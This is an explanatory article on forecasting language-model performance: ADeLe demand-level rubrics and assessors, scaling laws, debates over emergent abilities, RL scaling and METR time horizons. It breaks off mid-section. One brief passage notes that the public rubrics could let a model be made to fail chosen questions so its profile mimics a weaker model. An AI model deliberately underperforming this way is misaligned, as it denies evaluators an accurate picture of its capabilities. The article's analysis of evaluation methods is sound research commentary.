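The researchers started with 21,996 instances and removed about a quarter. GPT-4o first flagged questions that seemed ambiguous or subjective, or whose official answer seemed wrong. The researchers then dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. This cleaning reduces noise in the grades, but it also leaves the battery with fewer unclear questions than a chatbot's users would ask.

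### How to estimate an ability

To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences, researchers need its success rate at each level of that scale. But a question at level 2 for natural sciences may also require level 5 logic, and a model may fail it because of the logic. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question towards a scale only if the question doesn't have a higher level on any other scale. The question about the 58-year-old man counts towards applied sciences but not towards natural sciences or logic.

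They then fit a characteristic curve, which shows how the chance of success falls as the demand rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability, defined as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions. It should therefore succeed on more than half of the questions at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5.

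The researchers calculate ability as the area under the curve, which is close to the curve's midpoint for a strong model but noticeably higher for a weak one. With k = 1, a midpoint at level 4 gives an area of 4.02, and a midpoint at level 1 gives an area of 1.31. The area has the advantage that it can't be negative, even if a model fails most questions at every level.

The rule for choosing questions stops working at the top of the scale. Since no rating goes above 5, a question rated 5 for natural sciences counts towards that scale even if it is also rated 5 for logic and mathematics. A low success rate at level 5 may then be mostly due to demands other than natural sciences.

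Zhou and colleagues also intend these to be ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They suggest that doubling the level should halve the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). But on their curve, a model with an ability of 4 and k = 1 has log odds of 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, so doubling the level doesn't halve them. The main forecasts don't depend on this claim, because they come from decision trees, which use only the order of the levels.

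### Ability and performance

Unlike a model's average score, its ability is meant to stay the same when the mix of questions changes. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the 3,785 natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues consider repeating the 699 level-5 questions 500 times in this test. Those questions would far outnumber the rest, so the average would fall below 40%, which is about the model's success rate at level 5. Its ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change and the curve gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 questions.

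This is useful when benchmark designers keep adding harder questions. A company that saw the score drop from 62% to below 40% might think the model had got worse, even though only the test had changed.

The example works neatly because it repeats the same questions. Designers who want a harder test often pick questions because current models fail them. Some of those questions may be hard for reasons that the rubrics don't cover, such as a misleading phrase. Such questions would lower the success rate at level 5, and with it the estimated ability. The estimate is stable only if new questions at each level are about as hard for the model as the old ones.

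Item response theory also estimates abilities from a curve of this shape, but it estimates each question's difficulty from how a group of models answered it. These difficulty estimates can change when researchers add models to the group, and a question that no model has attempted has no estimate. ADeLe takes the levels from the rubrics, so it can rate a new question before any model has tried it, as forecasting requires. It needs only one model's answers to estimate that model's ability.

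### From demand levels to a forecast

The simplest way to forecast a model's success on a question is to compare the question's demand levels with the model's abilities. The preprint's introduction describes a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It predicts that the model will fail because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

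Zhou and colleagues give a formula for all 18 scales in the supplement to the 2026 version in *Nature*. For each scale, the chance of success is σ(a − d), where a is the ability, d is the demand, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The formula then averages these chances together with g, the chance of guessing the answer:

S = [ (Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r) / 19 ]^(1/r)

With r = 1, S is the ordinary average. Lower values of r give more weight to the scales on which the model is weakest. Of the three values the researchers tried, r = 0.25 ranked questions best.

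Suppose a model with an ability of 4 on every scale attempts the question about the 58-year-old man. Suppose also that nobody could guess the answer, so g is 0.

| Demand level | Number of scales at this level | Chance of success on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1 (natural sciences) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 (applied sciences) | 0.27 |

With r = 0.25, each chance is raised to the power of 0.25. The 18 results add up to 17.10, and dividing by 19 gives 0.90. Raising that to the fourth power gives a forecast of 66%.

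This forecast seems too high for a model with only a 27% chance of having the necessary medical knowledge. The formula lets the easy parts of a question make up for the hard part. If the model's ability in applied sciences rose from 4 to 6, the forecast would increase only to 69%. The formula also treats guessing as a nineteenth ability, so even a model with unlimited abilities would get a forecast of at most 81% on a question nobody can guess.

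The researchers offer this formula mainly because it is easy to interpret. Across the battery, its AUROC was 0.757 and its calibration error was 0.106. For their main results, they used a random forest, trained separately for each model on the 18 levels and unguessability. A tree can learn from a model's record that the model usually fails questions rated 5 for applied sciences, even if they are easy in every other respect. The random forest raised the AUROC to 0.838 and reduced the calibration error to about 0.01.

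Training the predictor takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, but each new request also needs ratings on 18 scales, and GPT-4o reasons through each one separately. For a short question, making the forecast may take more computation than running the model. Forecasts would take less computation if fewer scales were enough. With only the five most informative scales and unguessability, the AUROC was 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.747 on new benchmarks for all 19 features.

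### What benchmarks demand

The ratings also show what a benchmark requires, so Zhou and colleagues use them to check its sensitivity and specificity without running any model on it. A benchmark is sensitive if it covers a wide range of levels on the scale it is supposed to measure, and specific if it doesn't also make varying demands on other scales.

Many of the 20 benchmarks test abilities other than the intended one, cover too narrow a range of difficulty, or both. A set of questions from a Chinese civil service exam is meant to test logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model with good logic could fail them for lack of comprehension or knowledge. TimeQA, TempReason and TimeDial test reasoning about time, but cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish between models whose abilities are all above or all below that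 range. MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of difficulty, but on many scales at once.

Some of these profiles are based on few questions. The battery contains 29 instances from LiveBench's language benchmark and 56 from its reasoning benchmark, compared with 408 from the civil service exam.

The gaps are clearer in the battery as a whole. Most questions are rated 0 for social cognition and for spatio-physical reasoning, and few are rated high for verbal expression. The battery therefore provides little evidence for predicting whether a model can handle a tense negotiation.

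Features unrelated to ability also predict much of the models' success. A random forest that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability had an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that popular benchmarks don't measure only what they are meant to. But a long question is often hard in other ways, and volume correlates strongly with several of the ability scales. A forest that used only the other 16 scales had an AUROC of 0.827, so either set provides most of the information.

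### What the profiles showed about 15 models

The researchers tested six OpenAI models, from Babbage-002 to o1, five Llama models and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. The *Nature* version covers the same 15 models.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size. The larger Llama models had higher abilities on the knowledge scales than the smaller ones, and the small DeepSeek models did poorly. Reasoning models did better in logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and in social cognition. On those last two scales they still had some success at level 5, while most other models reached only about level 4.

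The result for social cognition is based on only about 300 questions. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, compared with 2,000 for the others, so some of the other models' failures on hard questions may have come from reaching the token limit.

In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model had only slightly higher abilities than the second largest. Zhou and colleagues read this as diminishing returns from size. They argue that accuracy scores would hide the pattern, since they level off near 100% anyway. But the comparison covers only five models in one family and four in the other, and the two largest Llama models come from different releases.

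A profile can also mislead if the model isn't trying to succeed. According to the preprint, a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to choose which questions a model should fail, so that its profile convincingly resembles a weaker model's.

### How well the assessor predicts success

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two that work from a question's text. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model they fine-tuned to predict success. They tested all three on held-out questions from familiar tasks, then on entire tasks and finally entire benchmarks left out of training.

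The table gives the AUROC for each assessor, with the calibration error in brackets. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. The last two rows come from the *Nature* supplement, in which Zhou and colleagues tried other ways of rating the questions.

| Features used by the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels from GPT-4o | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
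| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Text, with fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Demand levels from LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.803 (0.017) | 0.764 (0.025) | 0.714 (0.042) |
| One difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.729 (0.001) | 0.704 (0.043) | 0.699 (0.090) |

The supplement's final figures for the main assessor are nearly identical to the preprint's: 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. (Two of its captions appear to swap new tasks and new benchmarks. The table follows the preprint's labels.)

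On familiar tasks, the assessor based on demand levels ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model, but its probabilities were more accurate. It ranked questions better than the fine-tuned model on new tasks, and by a wider margin on new benchmarks. On the new benchmarks, it ranked a random success above a random failure about three times in four, while the assessor based on word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing.

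One likely reason is that embeddings mostly record a question's topic. If the chemistry benchmark in an assessor's training data was hard, the assessor might learn that questions about molecules usually lead to failure, and then predict failure on an easy chemistry question elsewhere. A low rating on the natural science scale would show that the question is easy.

The comparison favours the demand levels because they come from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter one that the researchers fine-tuned. When an instruction-tuned version of the small model rated the questions instead, the demand levels did worse than fine-tuning on familiar and new tasks but kept a small lead on new benchmarks, 0.714 to 0.692. Their calibration was still much better in all three tests. So the scales do seem to help with unfamiliar benchmarks, but part of the improvement in ranking comes from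 using a stronger model to rate the questions.

Comparison with a single difficulty rating is a harder test for the method. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this rating alone gave an AUROC of 0.699, only about 0.05 lower than using all 19 features.

The gap between predictions from the demand levels and from the single rating depends heavily on the model whose success the assessor is predicting. For GPT-4o, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.83 with the demand levels and 0.73 with the single rating. Averaged over the six reasoning models, it was 0.70 with the demand levels and 0.69 with the single rating. For the two largest DeepSeek models, the single rating ranked questions slightly better. On new tasks, the gap for the reasoning models was larger, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the demand levels and 0.69 for the single rating.

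The near-tie on new benchmarks matters because long reasoning is now standard in leading models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a lack of very hard questions. They also suspect that the training benchmarks miss many combinations of demands, and that more varied data could raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level for familiar tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been shown to account for the gap. For now, someone using the method with a reasoning model on a new benchmark can expect better-calibrated probabilities than from a simple difficulty rating, but not a much better ranking.

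### A language model rating tasks for language models

GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to filter them, graded the answers and was one of the 15 models under test. If it misunderstands a question, it may both rate the question as easy and answer it wrongly. The assessor predicted GPT-4o's success better than any other model's, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which might suggest that GPT-4o's ratings suit GPT-4o best.

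The supplement provides good evidence against this. When DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, rated the questions, the AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the questions it rated differently from the human raters. The average correlation was close to zero (−0.06), but with only 50 questions per scale, the individual correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, so this check is weak.

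The filtering is a more likely source of bias. The researchers removed questions when the two graders couldn't agree about GPT-4o's answer, but didn't repeat this for the other 14 models. The filtering could make GPT-4o look more predictable whichever model does the rating.

The human check is also limited, because all five raters helped write the paper and they reported that some questions were beyond their expertise. This problem will grow as the questions get harder, because a rater who can't solve a question may not see what makes it difficult. The same team also ran the tests of other raters, using the same battery, so a stronger check would have outside experts rate new questions in their own fields.

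### Human categories and machine failures

The scales come from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and their designers wanted people to understand them. But a language model's failures may not match the levels on these scales. For example, some models can do college mathematics but make mistakes on simple sums. A scale that puts basic arithmetic at level 1 will wrongly predict that these models get such sums right.

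Zhou and colleagues reply that the categories should be judged by how well they predict. They compared their scales with Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals, from remembering facts to evaluating ideas. They also tested a set of categories that sorts requests to language models by purpose, such as summarising or finding information. Each alternative had an AUROC of 0.659 on familiar tasks, far below the scales' 0.838. Adding the single difficulty rating raised the better of the two to only 0.765.

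This shows that the scales contain useful information, but not that each measures a separate ability. Conceptualisation correlates above 0.8 with two other scales, and five scales plus unguessability predict success on new benchmarks almost as well as the full set. The researchers advise against dropping the rest, because the most useful scales differ between model families. For example, Volume was among the ten most useful features for the OpenAI and Llama models, but not for DeepSeek's.

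The scales also can't capture failures that depend on wording. If a model answers a question correctly but fails a paraphrase of it, the two versions will usually have the same demand levels and the same forecast, so a forecaster who uses only these levels has to treat the difference as chance. A company that knows its model is sensitive to wording could add a feature for it, but that feature may not mean the same thing for other models.

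### Questions for stronger models

The strongest model in the study, o1, dates from December 2024 and already answered 84% of the battery correctly. On several scales it succeeded on more than half of the level 5 questions, the hardest in the data. Its ability on those scales, meaning the level at which its success rate would fall to 50%, is therefore above 5 and can only be estimated by extrapolating the fitted curve. To make the curve fall, Zhou and colleagues assume that success drops to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight as all the data combined.

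For models released since then, the battery may show little more than that their abilities are above 5. A related problem arises in training an assessor, which requires examples of failure. If a model fails only a few questions, many of those failures may come from ambiguous wording or wrong official answers rather than high demands.

The researchers propose adding harder questions and a second rubric that would divide everything now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Existing ratings below 5 would stay valid, and the estimated abilities of older models should barely change, since those models would fail most of the new questions.

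But the rule of thumb that defines the levels is hard to apply at levels that high. It implies that one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today, can answer a level 10 question. No survey could confirm such a rating, and few people could write the example questions. Higher levels would probably need to be defined another way, such as by how long an expert takes or how many steps a solution requires.

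### Agents and interactive tasks

The battery is narrower than the researchers' description of their method as "comprehensive, scalable and standardising", which Cambridge Judge Business School quotes in *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. It contains only text questions with answers that a program can check, and the researchers acknowledge in the preprint that few involve interaction or decisions that adapt to events.

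The researchers see this as a limit of the current battery rather than of the method, and invite others to write rubrics for images, robotics and other abilities. They also suggest scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's secondary authors, calls that extension particularly promising for safety, though its author admits to a likely bias. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, already uses the 18 demand levels to describe prompts.

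New rubrics may not be enough to rate the tasks that agents do. A rater can see everything that an exam question requires, but an agent's task changes as it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. If the airline's website works, the task may require little more than careful reading. If the payment fails halfway through, the agent has to find out whether the airline charged the card before trying again. The request is the same in both cases, so a rater would give it the same demand levels.

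A rater could estimate the average demands of such a task, or update the ratings as the agent works. Updating the ratings would make forecasts better informed but also later.

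## Predicting a model before it is trained

An assessor learns from a system's past results, so it can't be trained before the system exists. Developers still want forecasts at that stage, because training a large language model is very expensive and they have to decide whether the model will be worth the money. They usually train a series of small models and extrapolate from their results. This works well for predicting how accurately a larger model will predict text, but is less reliable for predicting its scores on particular tasks.

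### From compute to loss

A language model's loss in pre-training measures how badly it predicts the next token. For each token in a test text, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, known as compute:

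L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant estimated from the data. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million times more compute.

The gains are small but regular. The relation held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million, as long as the model and its training data grew together. The exact shape of the network made little difference. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can fit it to a few models trained with little compute and extend it to one trained with much more.

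The line can't continue forever, because no model can predict every word that a person will write next. Later versions of the law therefore add a floor, L∞:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

The floor corresponds to the part of the Brier score that no forecaster could remove for the biased coin. Because the slope α and the constant A vary between experiments, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local description of the data, not a universal law.

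### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the first, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the final losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The report calls the prediction highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

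The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI based it on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Again, the report gives no error figures.

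This was an easier test than forecasting the whole HumanEval score. OpenAI needed to estimate the small models' pass rates, so it excluded problems those models almost never solved. Those are the problems where a new ability would be most likely to appear.

The forecast was also for the average logarithm of the pass rate, which doesn't determine the score. For example, two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 30% each, but a model would on average solve 50% of the first pair and 30% of the second.

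Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) forecast a benchmark score in two steps:

1. Use small models to find how the loss on the benchmark's correct answers falls as compute grows.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy.

Suppose the loss L on a four-option test falls by 0.1 each time compute grows tenfold, and accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 1))). Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

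| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 34% |
| 10²¹ | 1.1 | 45% |
| 10²² | 1.0 | 63% |
| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 0.7 | 96% |

An error in the first step, predicting loss, matters most in the middle of the curve that relates loss to accuracy. If the true loss is 0.75 instead of 0.7, accuracy will be 94% instead of 96%. The same 0.05 error around a loss of 1.0 changes accuracy by nine percentage points.

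Meta's small models used up to 10²² FLOPs, and the largest Llama 3 model used 3,800 times as much compute. For the second step, which converts loss to accuracy, Meta also included its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the largest Llama 3 model's compute. This step therefore required much less extrapolation than the first, which relates compute to loss.

Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the model's performance on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but the text does not state the size of the error. The fine-tuned version of the model scored 96.9%. A forecast of accuracy this close to the maximum can be good even if the forecast of loss is not. An equally small error on a test where the model scored 60% would be stronger evidence for the method.

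Meta also found a case in which a small model's results predicted a large model's poorly. Adding the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of training improved the scores of its 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% and 6.4%, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the power of 20.

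| Accuracy per token | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A developer who tested the first two models on 100 questions each would probably see no correct answers from the first and about one from the second. Someone who looked only at these scores might conclude that the models were not improving, and would then be surprised by the last three. Accuracy per token would have shown steady improvement from the start.

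This example helps to explain a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of short sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

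Another of their examples was Word in Context, a test of word understanding. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected its design or training objective was the cause. A later model, PaLM, succeeded with roughly ten times more compute and no major change in design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring method. When they gave credit for partly correct sequences of digits on the addition problems, performance improved gradually as models grew, according to Quanta Magazine.

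Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also noted that they couldn't predict from the loss at what scale accuracy would start to rise.

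Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can also jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly, because a model's answer changes from wrong to right as soon as the correct option becomes more probable than every other option. This weakens the objection about classification. The objection about the timing of the rise is harder to answer, since a smooth loss curve is of little use to a forecaster who can't convert it into accuracy.

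Some jumps in ability may be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not all. In some experiments, training the same model several times from different random starting points gives results that fall into two separate clusters. The average of those runs could change smoothly with scale even though no single run is near it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures, such as word length. This suggests a real reorganisation in small models, but doesn't show that large ones acquire useful skills in the same way.

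A better scoring method doesn't remove the practical problem either, because someone who asks for a 20-digit account number needs all 20 digits. Smooth progress in accuracy per token makes a forecast possible, but a small error in that forecast can cause a large error in the predicted rate of exact answers. If a developer forecasts an accuracy per token of 97% and the true figure is 99%, the predicted rate of exact answers is 54% and the true rate is 82%.

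### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the whole remaining 0.6. A forecaster who predicted the 0.4 perfectly still wouldn't know whether the model would answer correctly.

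Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested this explanation on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked its training compute, and repeated this for each stage in the calculation of accuracy:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability among everything it could write.
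2. Researchers divide this by the total probability of the available options.
3. The option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, which is either right or wrong.

On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% after the second stage, and the third stage reduced the correlations further. Using a Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the correlation lost at the second stage, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options.

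Larger models often give higher probabilities to the wrong answers as well as the right one. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong answer on each question, but don't know whether such trends would extrapolate well.

Meta's successful forecast was also on ARC Challenge. The two results are compatible because Meta predicted the average score over the benchmark, while Schaeffer and colleagues examined single questions. A curve fitted to the average can account for the typical effect of the wrong options. It will fail if that effect changes in larger models, and the errors may not cancel out across questions.

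### How many tasks follow a regular trend?

Forecasters often use pre-training loss instead of compute because models with the same loss tend to get similar scores even if they differ in size. In the simplest case, a task's score is a linear function of the loss after a fixed transformation. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found that this relationship fit closely on 18 of them (39%).

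The other 28 tasks were irregular. On some, scores got worse as models improved at predicting text, or changed direction. On others, scores jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no visible trend. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks, so a developer could easily encounter the same problem.

The text that researchers use to measure loss can also change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using the question-answering task CoQA. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve faster when they measured loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to improve faster when they measured loss on computer code.

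They then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, and three showed different trends in the two studies. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the study whose models covered only a narrow range of losses, but the trend was clearer in the study with a wider range.

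The BoolQ result suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with better data. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that all their data come from two projects and that better methods may solve some of these problems. The 39% therefore applies to one set of models and tasks, and we can't use it as the chance that a forecast for another benchmark will succeed.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law based on training compute, without loss as an intermediate step. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) helps reconcile the two views. It says that accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments, but that forecasts of task performance are generally much noisier than forecasts of loss.

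*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even if the model's size and architecture change. This fits the CoQA result, where the training data differed. Some tasks can still be hard to forecast when the data stay the same, because a score that depends only on the loss can rise and then fall as the loss decreases.

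*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, rather than assuming a particular curve. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The method needs some of the model's earlier scores, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a training run but not whether to start one. Easy cases can also lower the average error, since a forecast of "no change" is accurate on a task where scores barely move.

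### Observational scaling laws

Few research groups can afford to train a series of models for every question they study. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead. This is difficult because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, so each model family has a different curve of score against compute.

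Ruan and colleagues assume that a few underlying capabilities, S, account for a model's performance on every task:

log odds of success = α + β·S

S = ν + θ·log(C)

The first equation is the same for all families. In the second, ν and θ describe how efficiently a particular family uses compute. Suppose two models from different families have the same training compute, but the first uses it more efficiently and reaches S = 2 while the second reaches S = 1. If α is −1 and β is 2, their chances of success are 95% and 73%. The models are at different points on the same curve, so a researcher can use both to fit it.

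To estimate S, the researchers combined standard benchmark scores from 77 models in 21 families. Three combinations of scores accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores. Within each family, the combination that accounted for the most variation rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The researchers then tested the method on harder forecasts. Using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B, they predicted how stronger models would do on several tasks that others had called emergent. When the data included many models close together in capability, the apparent jumps in performance became S-shaped curves. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

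For the GPT-4 forecast, however, they used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. This can help someone avoid running an expensive test, but it requires a finished model. To forecast before training, a developer also needs the second equation, whose constants are known only for existing model families. A new training method could change those constants.

The GPT-4 forecast was also made after the fact, which makes it easier to choose a method that works. To address this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves and committed to checking them against future models. Developers may also train newer models on tasks similar to the benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites evidence that this can make performance look more predictable while making it harder to separate the effect of scale from changes over time.

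### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did as well on average after pre-training alone as it did after further training on human preferences. A forecast for pre-training therefore covered most of what determined the final model's scores on those exams. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, has since become a central part of training, and pre-training loss doesn't measure its effect.

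Researchers have begun to fit scaling laws to reinforcement learning as well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and extended it to 100,000. For a second model, they extended a curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Both models followed the forecasts closely.

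These forecasts reach only two or three times beyond the data, compared with factors of thousands for GPT-4 and Llama 3. They also concern new questions of the same kind as those in training, so they don't show how well the models would do on other tasks.

It isn't clear which curve to use for longer forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped law with one in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles:

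R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) = R₀ + B·log(C / C_ref)

In the first law, R₀ is the starting score, A is the highest score that training can reach, and C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between R₀ and A. In the second law, R₀ is the score at a reference level of compute, C_ref. In both laws, B sets how fast the score rises, but its value differs.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, could reach 70%, and is halfway there after 100,000 GPU-hours. With B = 1, the first law gives 37% at 50,000 hours and 45% at 100,000. Fitting the second law to those two points gives these forecasts:

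| Training compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped law | Fixed gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 53% | 53% |
| 1,600,000 | 67% | 78% |

Someone planning to double the compute could use either law, but for a sixteenfold increase they would need to know whether the curve was about to flatten, and the early data can't show that. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that both laws fitted the observed data very well. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but varied more for coding and planning because training was noisy.

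Longer forecasts may be possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts for up to 100 times more compute in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. The choice of measure mattered there too, as Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players, were much more predictable than the average reward per game. The study didn't involve language models, so it doesn't show that the same range is possible for them.

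A finished model can also get better results by using more compute at run time, for example by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Wei and colleagues reported that asking models to write out their reasoning helped only above about 10²³ training FLOPs, so a developer who tried it on small models would have seen no benefit. Ruan and colleagues later reported that they could use weak models alone to predict the gains from this technique and from taking the most common of several answers. Their study predates the widespread use of models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, so the relations they found may not hold for those models.

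A forecast for a model that can make several attempts at each question has to specify how many it gets, and the average score for one attempt may not be enough to predict the score for several. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of first attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt at any question has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts raise the score to 65%. If the model always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others, the score stays at 10% however many attempts it makes.

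## Extrapolating capability trends over time

Scaling laws forecast a model's performance from its training compute, which people outside the company that trained the model often don't know. They can instead plot past models' results against release dates and extend the trend. Such trends have given useful forecasts of how quickly AI models would improve at software tasks that a program can grade, although forecasters have had to guess which period's trend to extend. The same trends are much weaker evidence that a model will succeed in another domain.

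### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, introduced the best-known of these measures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, however long the model itself works. METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

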